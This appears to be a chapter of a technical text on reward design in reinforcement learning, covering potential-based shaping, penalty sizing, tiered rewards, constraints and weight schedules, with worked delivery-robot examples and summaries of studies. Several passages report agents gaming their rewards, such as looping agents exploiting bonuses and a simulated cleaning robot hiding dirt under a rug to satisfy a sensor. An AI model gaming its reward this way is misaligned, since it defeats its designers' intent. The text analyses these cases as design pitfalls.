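In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped and the straight-line potential did not. The unshaped agent mainly struggled to find the opening. After roughly the first 100,000 steps, most of its failures came from running out of time, and in 88% of those episodes it never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening. The straight-line potential often rises towards the lava, which makes the wrong move look best one step ahead. It therefore gives immediate feedback without shortening the reward horizon.

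In the wall task, shaping did not help. The unshaped agent already scored 0.89 with the larger view and 0.94 with the smaller one, which left little room for improvement. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning. The shortest-path potential may have slowed it too, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.22). Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

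They also tested a bonus without the potential-based form. It rewarded the agent for any reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize an increase. The agent learned neither task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus. The bonus creates a positive cycle, in which stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0, roughly the same as going to the goal. The trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode.

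The study covers two small tasks and one untuned configuration of PPO. The shortest-path potential also used a full map that the agent never saw, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most studies of potential-based shaping and learning speed have also used grid worlds and other simple systems.

### Early deaths and the reward for standing still

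Both potentials increased deaths early in training. The next table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Shortest path | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight line | 0.533 | 0.582 |

The likely cause is the rule that keeps shaping from changing the optimal policy. The potential must be zero in every terminal state, so the step into lava earns 0 − Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so they give a fully trained agent no reason to choose lava. But an agent early in training learns from the rewards for individual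 steps, and these favor stepping into lava.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage this by lowering the potential by 0.118 on cells next to lava. The agent learned no faster, and its early death rate, 0.563, was no lower. Such a penalty can backfire because a lower potential beside the lava makes 0 − Φ(s) larger, so the change raised the reward for stepping into the lava. The change also penalised the opening, which is in the same row as the lava.

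The second side effect appears when the shaping reward is split into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress, and the second applies at every step, even when the agent stays still. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1 at the start, an agent standing there earns 0.01 per step. Like the delivery robot's rewards for driving around on the carpet, these rewards don't change the optimal policy. But PPO estimates advantages mostly from nearby rewards, and the software in this study also rescaled them. Summed without discounting, these rewards total 3.24 for an agent that stands at the start until the 324-step time limit, compared with about 0.1 for a successful 20-step trip.

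The per-step reward for standing still can't be the whole reason that, in the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, an episode that timed out earned more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, whereas all ten unshaped runs learned.

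One remaining possible cause is the part of PPO that estimates state values. Under shaping it has to learn V − Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position on a map it can't see. Another possible cause is the rescaling of rewards. Neither has been tested.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant to the potential doesn't change the designer's ranking of states, but it can determine whether the agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this using the first update in Q-learning. If every entry in the table starts at q, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q.

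With the perfect potential V*, the delivery robot earns 0 for the best moves and less for all others. If the starting value q is 1, the threshold is 0.1. Even the best move earns less than that, so the robot lowers its estimate and tries something else. If q is −1, the threshold is −0.1, and the robot treats a slightly bad move that earns −0.05 as an improvement worth repeating. Müller and Kudenko tested a perfect potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent converged quickly when q started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when it started at 1 or −1.

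In a table, the designer can simply change q. A neural network's initial outputs are harder to control, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. Adding c to every non-terminal state changes the reward for each ordinary move by (γ − 1)c. If an ordinary move has a task reward of r, the right constant satisfies

(γ − 1)c = (1 − γ)q − r

With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 per move and estimates that start at zero, c is −20. The reward for every ordinary move then rises by 1, which cancels the penalty and leaves only the designer's guidance.

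Müller and Kudenko tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 on a smaller set of grid tests. When only the goal carried a reward, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching constant. When each move carried a reward of −1, the matching constant was again the only one that worked, but some runs failed completely. On the final move of an episode, the agent gets back the potential, about 20 extra points here. They also treated the 250-step time limit as the end of an episode, so the agent received those points wherever it was, and in some runs it kept returning to that spot.

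The effect also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, the potential was the car's speed. Only two of the constants tested led to reliable solutions, zero and the one that raised each step's reward by 1, and the second gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, constants that raised the reward further ruined learning.

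### Choosing the distance, scale and offset

A designer with a map or simulator should use a distance that goes around obstacles. Without a map or simulator, subgoals at doorways or a rough plan of the rooms will often be safer than straight-line distance. A designer can check the potential by starting from several places and always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest potential. If this leads to a wall or a staircase, the agent will probably go there too.

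Müller and Kudenko show that the potential should stay between 0 and 1 when the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the agent's estimates start at zero. If the delivery robot's potential is 5 just before the goal, its last move gets a reward of 1 − 5 = −4, so the robot treats its first successful delivery as a mistake.

A potential that changes too little per step also causes problems. When the potential is nearly 1 and γ = 0.99, a step forward earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than about 0.01. If the designer spreads a rise from 0 to 1 evenly over 200 steps, each step adds only 0.005, and the robot receives a small penalty for every correct move in the second half of the trip. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by raising 32 to the power of the original potential, which makes the new potential grow exponentially. A step of 0.005 in the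 original then multiplies the new potential by 1.017, which more than offsets the 1% lost to discounting wherever the robot is.

The potential's offset determines the shaping reward for waiting and for ending an episode. A negative potential rewards both, which is risky if some episodes end in accidents. A positive potential penalizes both, so driving down the stairs no longer brings a shaping reward, but neither does reaching the goal, and the task reward has to compensate. In the MiniGrid wall task, 5 of the 10 runs with the raised potential still had a success rate below 5% after 500,000 steps, compared with 3 of 10 with the original potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't try the raised potential in lava, so its effect on early deaths is unknown. On a real staircase, the designer should rely on a barrier.

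Finding good settings takes extra training runs, which *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* counts as a drawback of shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues reduced the choice of potential to a single number, η, and their Atari experiments still took about 1,600 days of GPU time. A designer who tries ten potentials and reports the fastest should include the training spent on the other nine when calculating how much training shaping saved.

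## Writing a lasting preference as a bonus or penalty

Potential-based shaping cancels the carpet penalty when the robot steps off the carpet. A lasting preference needs a term that is not cancelled this way, such as a fixed penalty for each carpet cell. This term can change which route is best, depending on its size.

### Sizing a penalty

Suppose the designer subtracts c every time the robot enters a carpet cell. The short route enters carpet on its second and third moves, so its return falls by 0.9c + 0.81c = 1.71c, to 0.729 − 1.71c. The long route's return stays at 0.590, so it becomes the better choice once c exceeds 0.081.

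There is also an upper limit on c. If boxes block the long route, the robot can either cross the carpet or stand still, and standing still earns 0. Once c exceeds 0.729/1.71 = 0.426, standing still earns more than crossing, so the robot never delivers the parcel. A designer who wants the robot to avoid the carpet when possible but always deliver the parcel needs to set c between 0.081 and 0.426.

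Within that range, c determines how long a detour the robot will take. The last column of the table is for a robot that chooses between the short route and the six-move route using the Boltzmann rule with β = 10.

| Penalty c | Return of short route | Longest carpet-free route the robot prefers | Trips across the carpet with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.644 | 5 moves | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.558 | 6 moves | 42% |
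| 0.2 | 0.387 | 10 moves | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 15 moves | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.045 | 30 moves | 0.4% |

A penalty just above 0.081 is enough for a robot that always takes the best route, but a robot that keeps some randomness needs a larger one. The same difference appears in work on safety, where the designer wants to rule out a behaviour. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when a constant penalty leads to the same behaviour as an outright ban. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a large enough penalty does so for an agent that only maximises its return. For an agent that also earns reward for acting randomly, the paper proves only that a large enough penalty brings the policy within any chosen tolerance of safety.

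The right penalty size also depends on the building. If the two routes take 8 and 10 moves, with carpet in the same place, the limits fall to 0.053 and 0.280. A penalty of 0.3 works in the first building, but in the second it stops deliveries whenever boxes block the long route. One of the objections to hand-set penalties in *ROSARL* (2023) is that an expert has to choose them again for each environment. Its method searches for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as unlikely as possible to reach an unsafe state, since a smaller one permits unsafe behaviour and a much larger one can slow learning.

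A harm that comes long after the mistake needs a larger penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step. Suppose task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent can continue for H steps after a fatal mistake. At best it earns r_max for those H steps and −C from then on, while a safe agent earns at least r_min for ever. Safe actions therefore win if

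C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 0.11 if the harm comes after one step and 1.87 if it comes after ten.

Timing may also explain a result in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A simulated robot had to vacuum up four patches of dirt, one at a time, and take each to a bin. Its reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, so hiding a patch under a rug scored as well as removing it. The trained robot covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward for each patch covered, and another 2 if the episode ended with the robot still holding dirt. A robot trained with these penalties covered no patches and delivered two.

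The new robot also ended its run holding a patch it had never delivered, which is one of the two penalised behaviours, although Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming. Picking up a patch earned a reward of 1 immediately, while the penalty for keeping it came only at the 40th and last step. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts for less than that reward if the robot picks up the patch at least 14 steps before the end. The experiment also doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

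Choosing the size of a bonus or penalty becomes much harder when there are several preferences. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each preference, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker preference alone, the agent met the requirement at every weight and also navigated well at many of them. With the marker and lava preferences, it met both requirements and navigated well in only 2 of the 49 combinations. With all three preferences, it did so in none of the 343 combinations. Designers usually choose such weights by trial and error, and this search suggests that a few attempts will often fail.

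### Bonuses and positive cycles

Bonuses carry a different risk. Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus b for each step towards the goal and charges nothing for stepping back. When the robot is one move from the goal, finishing earns 1 + b. If it steps back and forth instead, it earns b on every second move:

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²) = 4.74b

This is more than 1 + b once b exceeds 0.268, so the best policy is to hover next to the goal forever. A smaller bonus can distract an agent that gives more weight to the future. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.021 is enough. Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's looping MiniGrid agents both exploited bonuses of this kind.

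A designer can remove the cycle by penalising steps back, but if the penalty follows the potential-based formula exactly, the term no longer expresses a lasting preference. To express one, penalising the unwanted behaviour is usually safer than rewarding its opposite. For example, if the designer replaces a carpet penalty with a bonus for every step on bare floor, a robot that stays on bare floor for ever collects ten times the bonus, so a bonus above 0.1 makes lingering better than delivering.

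Penalties can create the opposite problem, because an agent may end the episode early to avoid them. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 for every step it spends on carpet, even when it stands still. It starts in the middle of a carpeted hall, six moves from the goal, and five of those moves end on carpet. Delivering is worth 0.590 − 0.819 = −0.229, and standing still for ever is worth −2. If driving down a nearby staircase ends the episode without a penalty, that is the best policy. Roy and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider how episodes end before choosing between a bonus and a penalty.

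### Style in game characters

Game designers often want this kind of preference, because a character that moves oddly spoils the game even if it reaches its goal. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) describe in *Acting with Style* why designers struggle to get it from reinforcement learning. The usual method adds a style reward to the task reward. If the style reward is too small, nothing visible changes, and if it is too large, the character neglects the task. Each new ratio needs another training run, and an earlier interview study they cite found that this could take weeks. Designers also can't easily picture behaviour that is "two parts style to one part task". The people who decide on a game's style are often not the engineers who could change the code.

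In their example, an agent has to get round two walls to reach a goal. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes the example in more detail. With only the task reward, the agent scraped along the walls because that was the shortest path. Adding a penalty for being near the walls could send it on an exaggerated detour. When the ratio of penalty to task reward was badly chosen, the agent drove to the point farthest from the walls and stayed there.

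In the first of three proposals by Aytemiz and colleagues, designers watch pairs of short clips and pick the one they prefer in each pair. A model learns a style reward from their choices, so designers don't have to write a formula for style. The agent can already do the task before this stage, so it needs less training for each new style. In the wall example, 50 comparisons were enough when style was measured by average distance from the nearest wall.

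The second proposal is to add the style reward in potential-based form. This fits the aim poorly, because scraping along the wall remains optimal under the theorem. Aytemiz and colleagues acknowledge that this form doesn't change the resulting behaviour and recommend it because it makes that behaviour easier to reach. Yet Microsoft Research reports that this form helped the agent show the desired style while keeping its task reward high.

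There are at least two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped training before it returned to the shortest path, or the program may have left out the discount factor, which can create a lasting preference by accident, as in the carpet example. Microsoft Research describes the method as subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current one. If the program did exactly that, it left the agent with an ordinary style reward at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that is a lasting style preference at 1% of its original strength.

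The third proposal fits a lasting preference better. The designer sets a minimum task performance, such as "finish the level in 30 seconds", and the program makes the character's driving as reckless as it can within that limit. The program lowers the weight on style as task performance falls towards the minimum. In the wall example, the agent started with a task reward of 150. With a minimum of 150, it could not give up any task reward, so it stayed close to the walls. As the designer lowered the minimum to 110, the agent moved farther from them. The example was one simple navigation task, and the team had not yet tested the method with designers.

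### Ranking several preferences

A designer may prefer to say which outcomes matter more rather than choose exact weights. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) does this for tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid, where reaching either ends the task. In the paper, one policy dominates another if, for every number of steps t, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal by then and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and for some t it is strictly better on at least one of the two. This is a partial order that leaves many pairs of policies unranked. For example, if one policy has a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal and an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle, neither dominates the other.

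Zhou and colleagues proved that the agent's best policy is never a dominated one if the rewards satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from moving among ordinary states forever. Reaching the goal at step t + 1 instead of t changes the return by γᵗ[r_background − (1 − γ)r_goal], which is negative under this rule. Reaching an obstacle one step later raises the return for the same reason. A policy that reaches goals sooner and obstacles later therefore has a higher return, so a dominated policy can't be the best.

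The rule doesn't require the designer to know how actions affect the environment, and it is much more reliable than choosing rewards by common sense. In a small grid with lava, Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions that ranked lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal. Of these, 90.5% led to dominated policies. For example, with γ = 0.9, rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary cells and 0 for the goal make endless wandering worth −9, so the agent does better to enter the lava, which ends the episode with a reward of −1, than to keep wandering.

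With more than two kinds of outcome, each tier's reward must satisfy a similar inequality with the next, and none may be positive:

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … ≤ 0

For the delivery robot, the tiers could be −0.11 for carpet, −0.01 for bare floor and 0 for the goal. The short route is worth −0.198 and the long one −0.041, so the robot avoids the carpet. But if boxes block the long route, the robot wanders on bare floor forever, because that is worth −0.1, which is still better than the short route. Any values that satisfy the inequalities have this effect, because they make one carpet cell worse than staying on bare floor forever. The method suits a designer who would give up the delivery to save the carpet, while a milder preference needs a penalty of limited size.

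Tiered rewards also sped up learning in several grid worlds, but their size grows quickly with the number of tiers. With γ = 0.99, each tier's reward must be more than 100 times as negative as the one above. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0 for a neural network, the upper tiers became almost indistinguishable. In a task with four rooms, using more than five tiers slowed learning.

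Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, rank requirements in three classes: safety first, then the target, then comfort. A racing car, for instance, must not hit a wall, should complete a lap, and should preferably steer smoothly. An earlier version, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), gives the method's formula. Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies it by the scores of all the more important requirements. With a safety score of 1, half a lap completed and a comfort score of 0.8, the sum is

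Ψ = 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9

If the car hits the wall, safety and the whole sum fall to 0, so comfort can't make up for a crash. The program uses Ψ as a potential and adds Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) to a task reward of 1 for reaching the target.

Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the task reward. This guarantee protects the target but not the preference for comfort, because the task reward gives a jerky lap and a smooth one the same value of 1. Safety affects the task reward only because a crash ends the episode before the car can finish the lap. The formula makes no exception for terminal states, so the last state's score stays in the return. This favours cars that finish safely, but it breaks a condition of the invariance theorem.

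In practice, agents that Berducci and colleagues trained with the comfort requirements were more comfortable in all the tasks than agents trained without them. One likely reason is that so many policies tie under the task reward that the shaping can steer the agent towards a comfortable one during training. Another is that the two learning algorithms used in the experiments normally discount future rewards. Because the formula has no γ, discounting would again leave a small reward for Ψ at every step. Fixed weights were less reliable in the same experiments, working in some tasks but doing poorly in harder ones, such as making a two-legged robot walk.

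To guarantee that comfort affects the best policy, the designer can take it out of the potential and charge for discomfort at every step. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, make this separation in a reward for choosing hospital treatments:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ measures the patient's health, C(a) is the burden of a treatment and λ is the weight given to that burden. The burdens add up over the stay, while the health terms cancel except for the first and last. But Xu and colleagues include no separate reward for survival, so the final Φ has to reward it. If a programmer set the final Φ to zero, as the invariance theorem requires, every policy would receive the same total for health, and the best policy would be to give no treatment.

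### Constraints, vectors and restricted actions

Roy and colleagues avoid choosing penalty weights by letting the designer state how often a behaviour may occur. During training, the program raises the penalty for that behaviour while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. A limit can also produce behaviour that a fixed penalty can't reliably achieve. If the delivery robot may enter one carpet cell per trip on average, its best policy is to take each route half the time, for an average return of 0.66. A fixed penalty makes one route strictly better, except at exactly 0.081, where the routes tie and the robot has no reason to alternate. However, if the agent takes a long time to discover the required behaviour, the penalty can grow so large that it destabilises learning. Roy and colleagues counter this by making the weights on the task and the preferences sum to 1.

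Another option is to keep the rewards separate, as a vector, and look for the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one measure without losing on another. The robot's designer would see a return of 0.729 with two carpet cells and 0.590 with none, and choose between them after training. This method can find compromises that would never be best under a penalty. Suppose a third route takes five moves and enters one carpet cell, on its second move. It is worth 0.656 − 0.9c, so it beats the long route only if c is below 0.073 and the short route only if c is above 0.09. No penalty makes it the best route, but it is on the Pareto front with the other two. However, the program has to learn several policies, and someone has to choose between them. Potential-based shaping can still help with the learning, since Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance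 under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it leaves the true Pareto front unchanged.

The designer can also restrict the robot's actions instead of changing the reward. A ban on entering carpet works from the first day of training, before a penalty has taught the robot anything, but it also prevents deliveries whenever the long route is blocked. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) tests a softer rule. A program called a shield replaces the robot's chosen action with the one the user prefers, if the preferred action is safe and its estimated Q-value is at least as high as that of the chosen action.

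For the delivery robot, the result depends on what it has already learned. If it has learned both routes, the shield lets it cross the carpet, because 0.729 is more than 0.590. If all its estimates start at zero, the shield redirects every attempt at the short route, and the preference lasts only because the robot never learns that the short route is better. Angelopoulos and colleagues keep the shield on after training because the learned policy may not include the preferred actions. In their study, 26 people found a robot easier to understand when it followed their preferences and explained its choices than when it did neither.

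A cap on unwanted behaviour can give a firmer guarantee than a penalty. In Osei's grid, every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends the episode delivered, covered or still in the robot's grip. If the program limits the covered and still-held patches to K in total, the robot delivers at least the number that disappeared minus K in every episode. Osei proved this but didn't train a robot with the cap. A robot that leaves all four patches alone satisfies the cap, so the designer still needs a reward that makes cleaning worthwhile.

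## Changing the shaping weight over time

A penalty of 0.2 for each carpet cell keeps a trained delivery robot off the carpet, but it can stop an untrained one from learning to deliver. Early in training the robot often wanders onto carpet and rarely reaches the goal, so it may learn to stand still. The designer can avoid this by starting with a small shaping weight w and raising it later. A weight that falls during training suits a shaping reward that is only there to help an untrained agent learn.

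Both are schedules, which change the reward from one part of training to the next. Rewards can also depend on time within an episode, as when the robot loses reward for every move or must arrive by a deadline. Such a rule is the same in every episode, so the robot can learn it and plan for it.

### Step costs and deadlines

If the designer subtracts 0.05 for every move, the short route returns 0.557 and the long route 0.356, so the gap between them grows from 0.139 to 0.201. This per-move penalty gives the robot a lasting preference for speed, which works against its preference for a clean carpet. The carpet penalty c must now exceed 0.117, up from 0.081, to keep the robot on the long route.

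The step cost also raises the upper limit on c. Standing still forever now earns −0.5 instead of 0, so a robot whose long route is blocked will cross the carpet for any c below 0.618, up from 0.426. The range of workable penalties is therefore wider. As with other penalties, the step cost stops if an accident ends the episode.

A deadline needs more care, because its effect depends on how much time the robot has already used. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 if it makes a sixth move. The long route takes six moves, so its return falls to 0.295. With a carpet penalty of 0.2 and no step cost, the short route has a return of 0.387, so the deadline makes the robot cross the carpet after all. A robot that has lost two moves to an obstacle may need to choose differently from one that reached the same cell without delay. If the robot observes only its position, it can't tell these situations apart, so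 the designer should make the number of moves used so far part of the state.

### Fading a term out or in

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, compare three common schedules. If t counts training updates and N is the length of the fade, they are:

- Step: w = 1 while t ≤ N, and 0 afterwards
- Linear: w = max(1 − t/N, 0)
- Cosine: w = ½[1 + cos(π min(t, N)/N)]

The cosine schedule changes slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle. The designer uses 1 − w to fade a term in, and w_min + (1 − w_min)w to stop the fade at a floor w_min.

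Fading out suits learning guidance that would change the best policy if it stayed, such as a bonus for each step towards the goal, but it doesn't suit a lasting preference. If the weight w on the carpet penalty of 0.2 falls linearly from 1 to 0, the short route becomes the better one again when 0.2w drops below 0.081. This happens when w falls below 0.405, after 59.5% of the schedule. With a cosine schedule it happens after 56.1%, and with a step schedule it happens only when the penalty disappears.

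To keep the preference, the designer needs a floor above 0.405, and a higher one if the robot keeps some randomness in its choices.

A robot may keep avoiding the carpet for some time after the weight falls below 0.405. It learned its low estimate for the short route when the penalty was higher, and it corrects that estimate only when it tries the route again. A designer who stops training soon after the fade could easily conclude that the preference has survived. Training for longer at the final weight would test whether it has.

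Fading in a penalty is useful when the penalty should be permanent but would hinder an agent early in training. If the carpet penalty's weight rises linearly from 0 to 1, crossing the carpet remains the best policy for the first 40.5% of the schedule. The robot can learn the value of a delivery during that time. However, it first learns a route it will later have to abandon, and it must still be exploring enough then to find the other route.

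Fading in a penalty is equivalent to applying the full penalty from the start and adding a temporary shaping reward of (1 − w)c that offsets part of it. Knox and colleagues recommend this arrangement for crash penalties.

### Changing potentials and the pairing rule

A potential-based term doesn't need to fade out to protect the optimal policy, but designers sometimes fade it anyway, or revise the potential as they learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential preserves the ranking of policies if the shaping reward has the form

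F_t = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

Here t counts moves. The old state gets the potential in effect when the agent leaves it, and the new state gets the one in effect when the agent arrives. The shaping rewards then telescope as they do for a fixed potential, leaving only −Φ₀(s₀).

Under Bahrpeyma's conditions, the discount factor must be below 1, and the task reward and transition probabilities must not change. The program must have access to each potential when that potential applies. The conditions on bounds and terminal states are the same as for fixed potentials, with a single bound covering all the potentials used over time. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for example, uses a time-dependent potential that becomes zero at the last step of an episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on the theorem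 to keep improving its potential throughout training.

The guarantee is narrower when the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, as in Adamczyk and colleagues' method. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem then applies to a larger process whose state includes those estimates, and so doesn't guarantee invariance in the original task.

A changing weight raises the same issue, because w_tΦ is itself a changing potential. The obvious way to fade the term is to multiply the whole shaping reward by the current weight:

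w_t[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)]

This breaks the cancellation. Each state's potential enters the return once with the weight from the move that reached the state and once with the weight from the move that left it. If the terminal potential is zero, the discounted total is

−w₀Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(w_{t−1} − w_t)Φ(s_t)

where the sum runs over the states between the start and the end. That sum depends on the route, so it can change which route is best. The correct form gives each potential its own weight:

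γw_{t+1}Φ(s_{t+1}) − w_tΦ(s_t)

The table shows both forms applied to the robot's short route. The potential is −0.5 on carpet and 0 elsewhere, and the weight falls by 0.2 with each move.

| Move | Weight at departure | Contribution to return, one weight per move | Contribution to return, paired weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3240 | −0.2430 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0243 | 0.0972 |
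| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1458 | 0.1458 |
| Total | | −0.1539 | 0 |

With one weight per move, the penalty for entering the carpet gets a higher weight than the bonus that offsets it on leaving. The short route's return falls to 0.575, below the long route's 0.590, so the schedule unintentionally creates a preference for bare floor. With paired weights, the short route keeps its return of 0.729.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to change w only between episodes. Every difference w_{t−1} − w_t within an episode is then zero, so the sum is zero too. A slow schedule also does little harm. If w falls from 1 to 0 over a million moves, γ is 0.99 and Φ stays between −1 and 1, the sum never exceeds 0.0001. The risk comes from weights that change substantially within every episode, as in the table. None of the scheduled methods in Bahrpeyma's survey uses the paired form.

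### A two-stage reward for robots

The best evidence for fading a preference in comes from Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They trained simulated robots to do tasks while also moving smoothly or saving effort. Their reward was

(1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

In the first stage, the weight on the behaviour terms, w, was 0 and the robot learned only the task. The program started the second stage once the average task reward had stopped rising and was at least 1.5 times what a random policy earned. It then raised w linearly to its final value over 200,000 steps. A final value of 0.25 gives the behaviour terms a third as much influence as the task terms, and 0.75 gives them three times as much.

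The comparison agents used the same algorithms but trained on the full reward from the start. The tests covered a mobile robot, 12 control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with an added penalty on acceleration, and four manipulation tasks from ManiSkill3 with added terms for jerk, effort and smoothness.

| Test | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
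| Control Suite, full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot, success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Manipulation, success rate (final w = 0.25) | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Manipulation, full reward (final w = 0.25) | 0.282 | 0.349 |

The gain in full reward matters most, because it means that the agents trained on the full reward from the start had missed behaviour that would have earned them more of it. The behaviour terms had probably discouraged them from exploring. In a task that required spinning an object with a finger, the comparison agents never learned to spin it, while the two-stage agents did so almost perfectly.

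When the final weight on the manipulation tasks was 0.75, both methods had success rates near 0%. A schedule can help an agent find the best behaviour under the final reward, but it doesn't change which behaviour that is. If the behaviour terms are strong enough, an agent may earn more by keeping still than by doing the task. In some environments the two-stage agents earned less of the full reward than the comparison agents. This happened mostly where agents learned little of the task and collected reward from the behaviour terms instead.

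Having a schedule mattered much more than its details. Freitag and colleagues compared an immediate switch with linear and cosine transitions lasting 50,000 to 200,000 steps. The results were similar, though longer transitions did slightly better. Starting the second stage at 250,000 steps was too early, but it still beat training on the full reward throughout. Starting at 500,000 or a million steps worked about as well as waiting for the task reward to level off.

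Two other rules started the second stage only once the agent passed a fixed threshold, one on its task reward and the other on a measure of how well its policy fitted its value estimates. In a task with a simulated fish, the agents never passed either threshold, so the second stage never began. Their task rewards were high because they had never trained on the behaviour terms. A designer who uses a threshold should therefore also set a point in training at which the preference is introduced even if the agent hasn't passed it.

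These results come from three training runs per setting, or two in one of the side experiments. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of self-driving trucks that found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective. They argue that the method works only when the agent can learn the task without the behaviour terms and those terms hinder the exploration it needs.

### A delayed penalty for falling

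An earlier experiment shows how a designer can find out which term to delay. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over obstacles in Bipedal Walker Hardcore. The reward included a bonus for forward progress and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the robot falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to stand still.

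Their agent learned a separate value estimate for each part of the reward. They could then measure a part's influence by removing its estimate and calculating how much the next update to the robot's action would change. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress, and the agent's value estimate for progress was close to zero. Later in training, the reward for progress had more influence than the penalty.

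MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started the weight of the falling penalty at about 0.01 and raised it towards 1. Over ten trials, the agents made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant penalty. The schedule made learning faster, but the same algorithm eventually produced good walkers without it.

It is unclear how fast the weight changed. MacGlashan and colleagues write that it came close to 1 after a million updates, but the formula and constants they give would take it to 0.99 after about 6,700 updates. A designer copying the method should therefore tune the length of the fade.

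### A fading potential in chip design

In *PhysEDA*, Yang (2026) used a cosine schedule to lower the weight on the shaping reward to a small minimum, because a strong shaping term can overwhelm the task reward and slow learning. The agent placed capacitors on a chip to steady its power supply, and a simulator scored the layout only after the last capacitor was in place. The shaping potential rose when capacitors were near the point of measurement and fell when they were clustered together.

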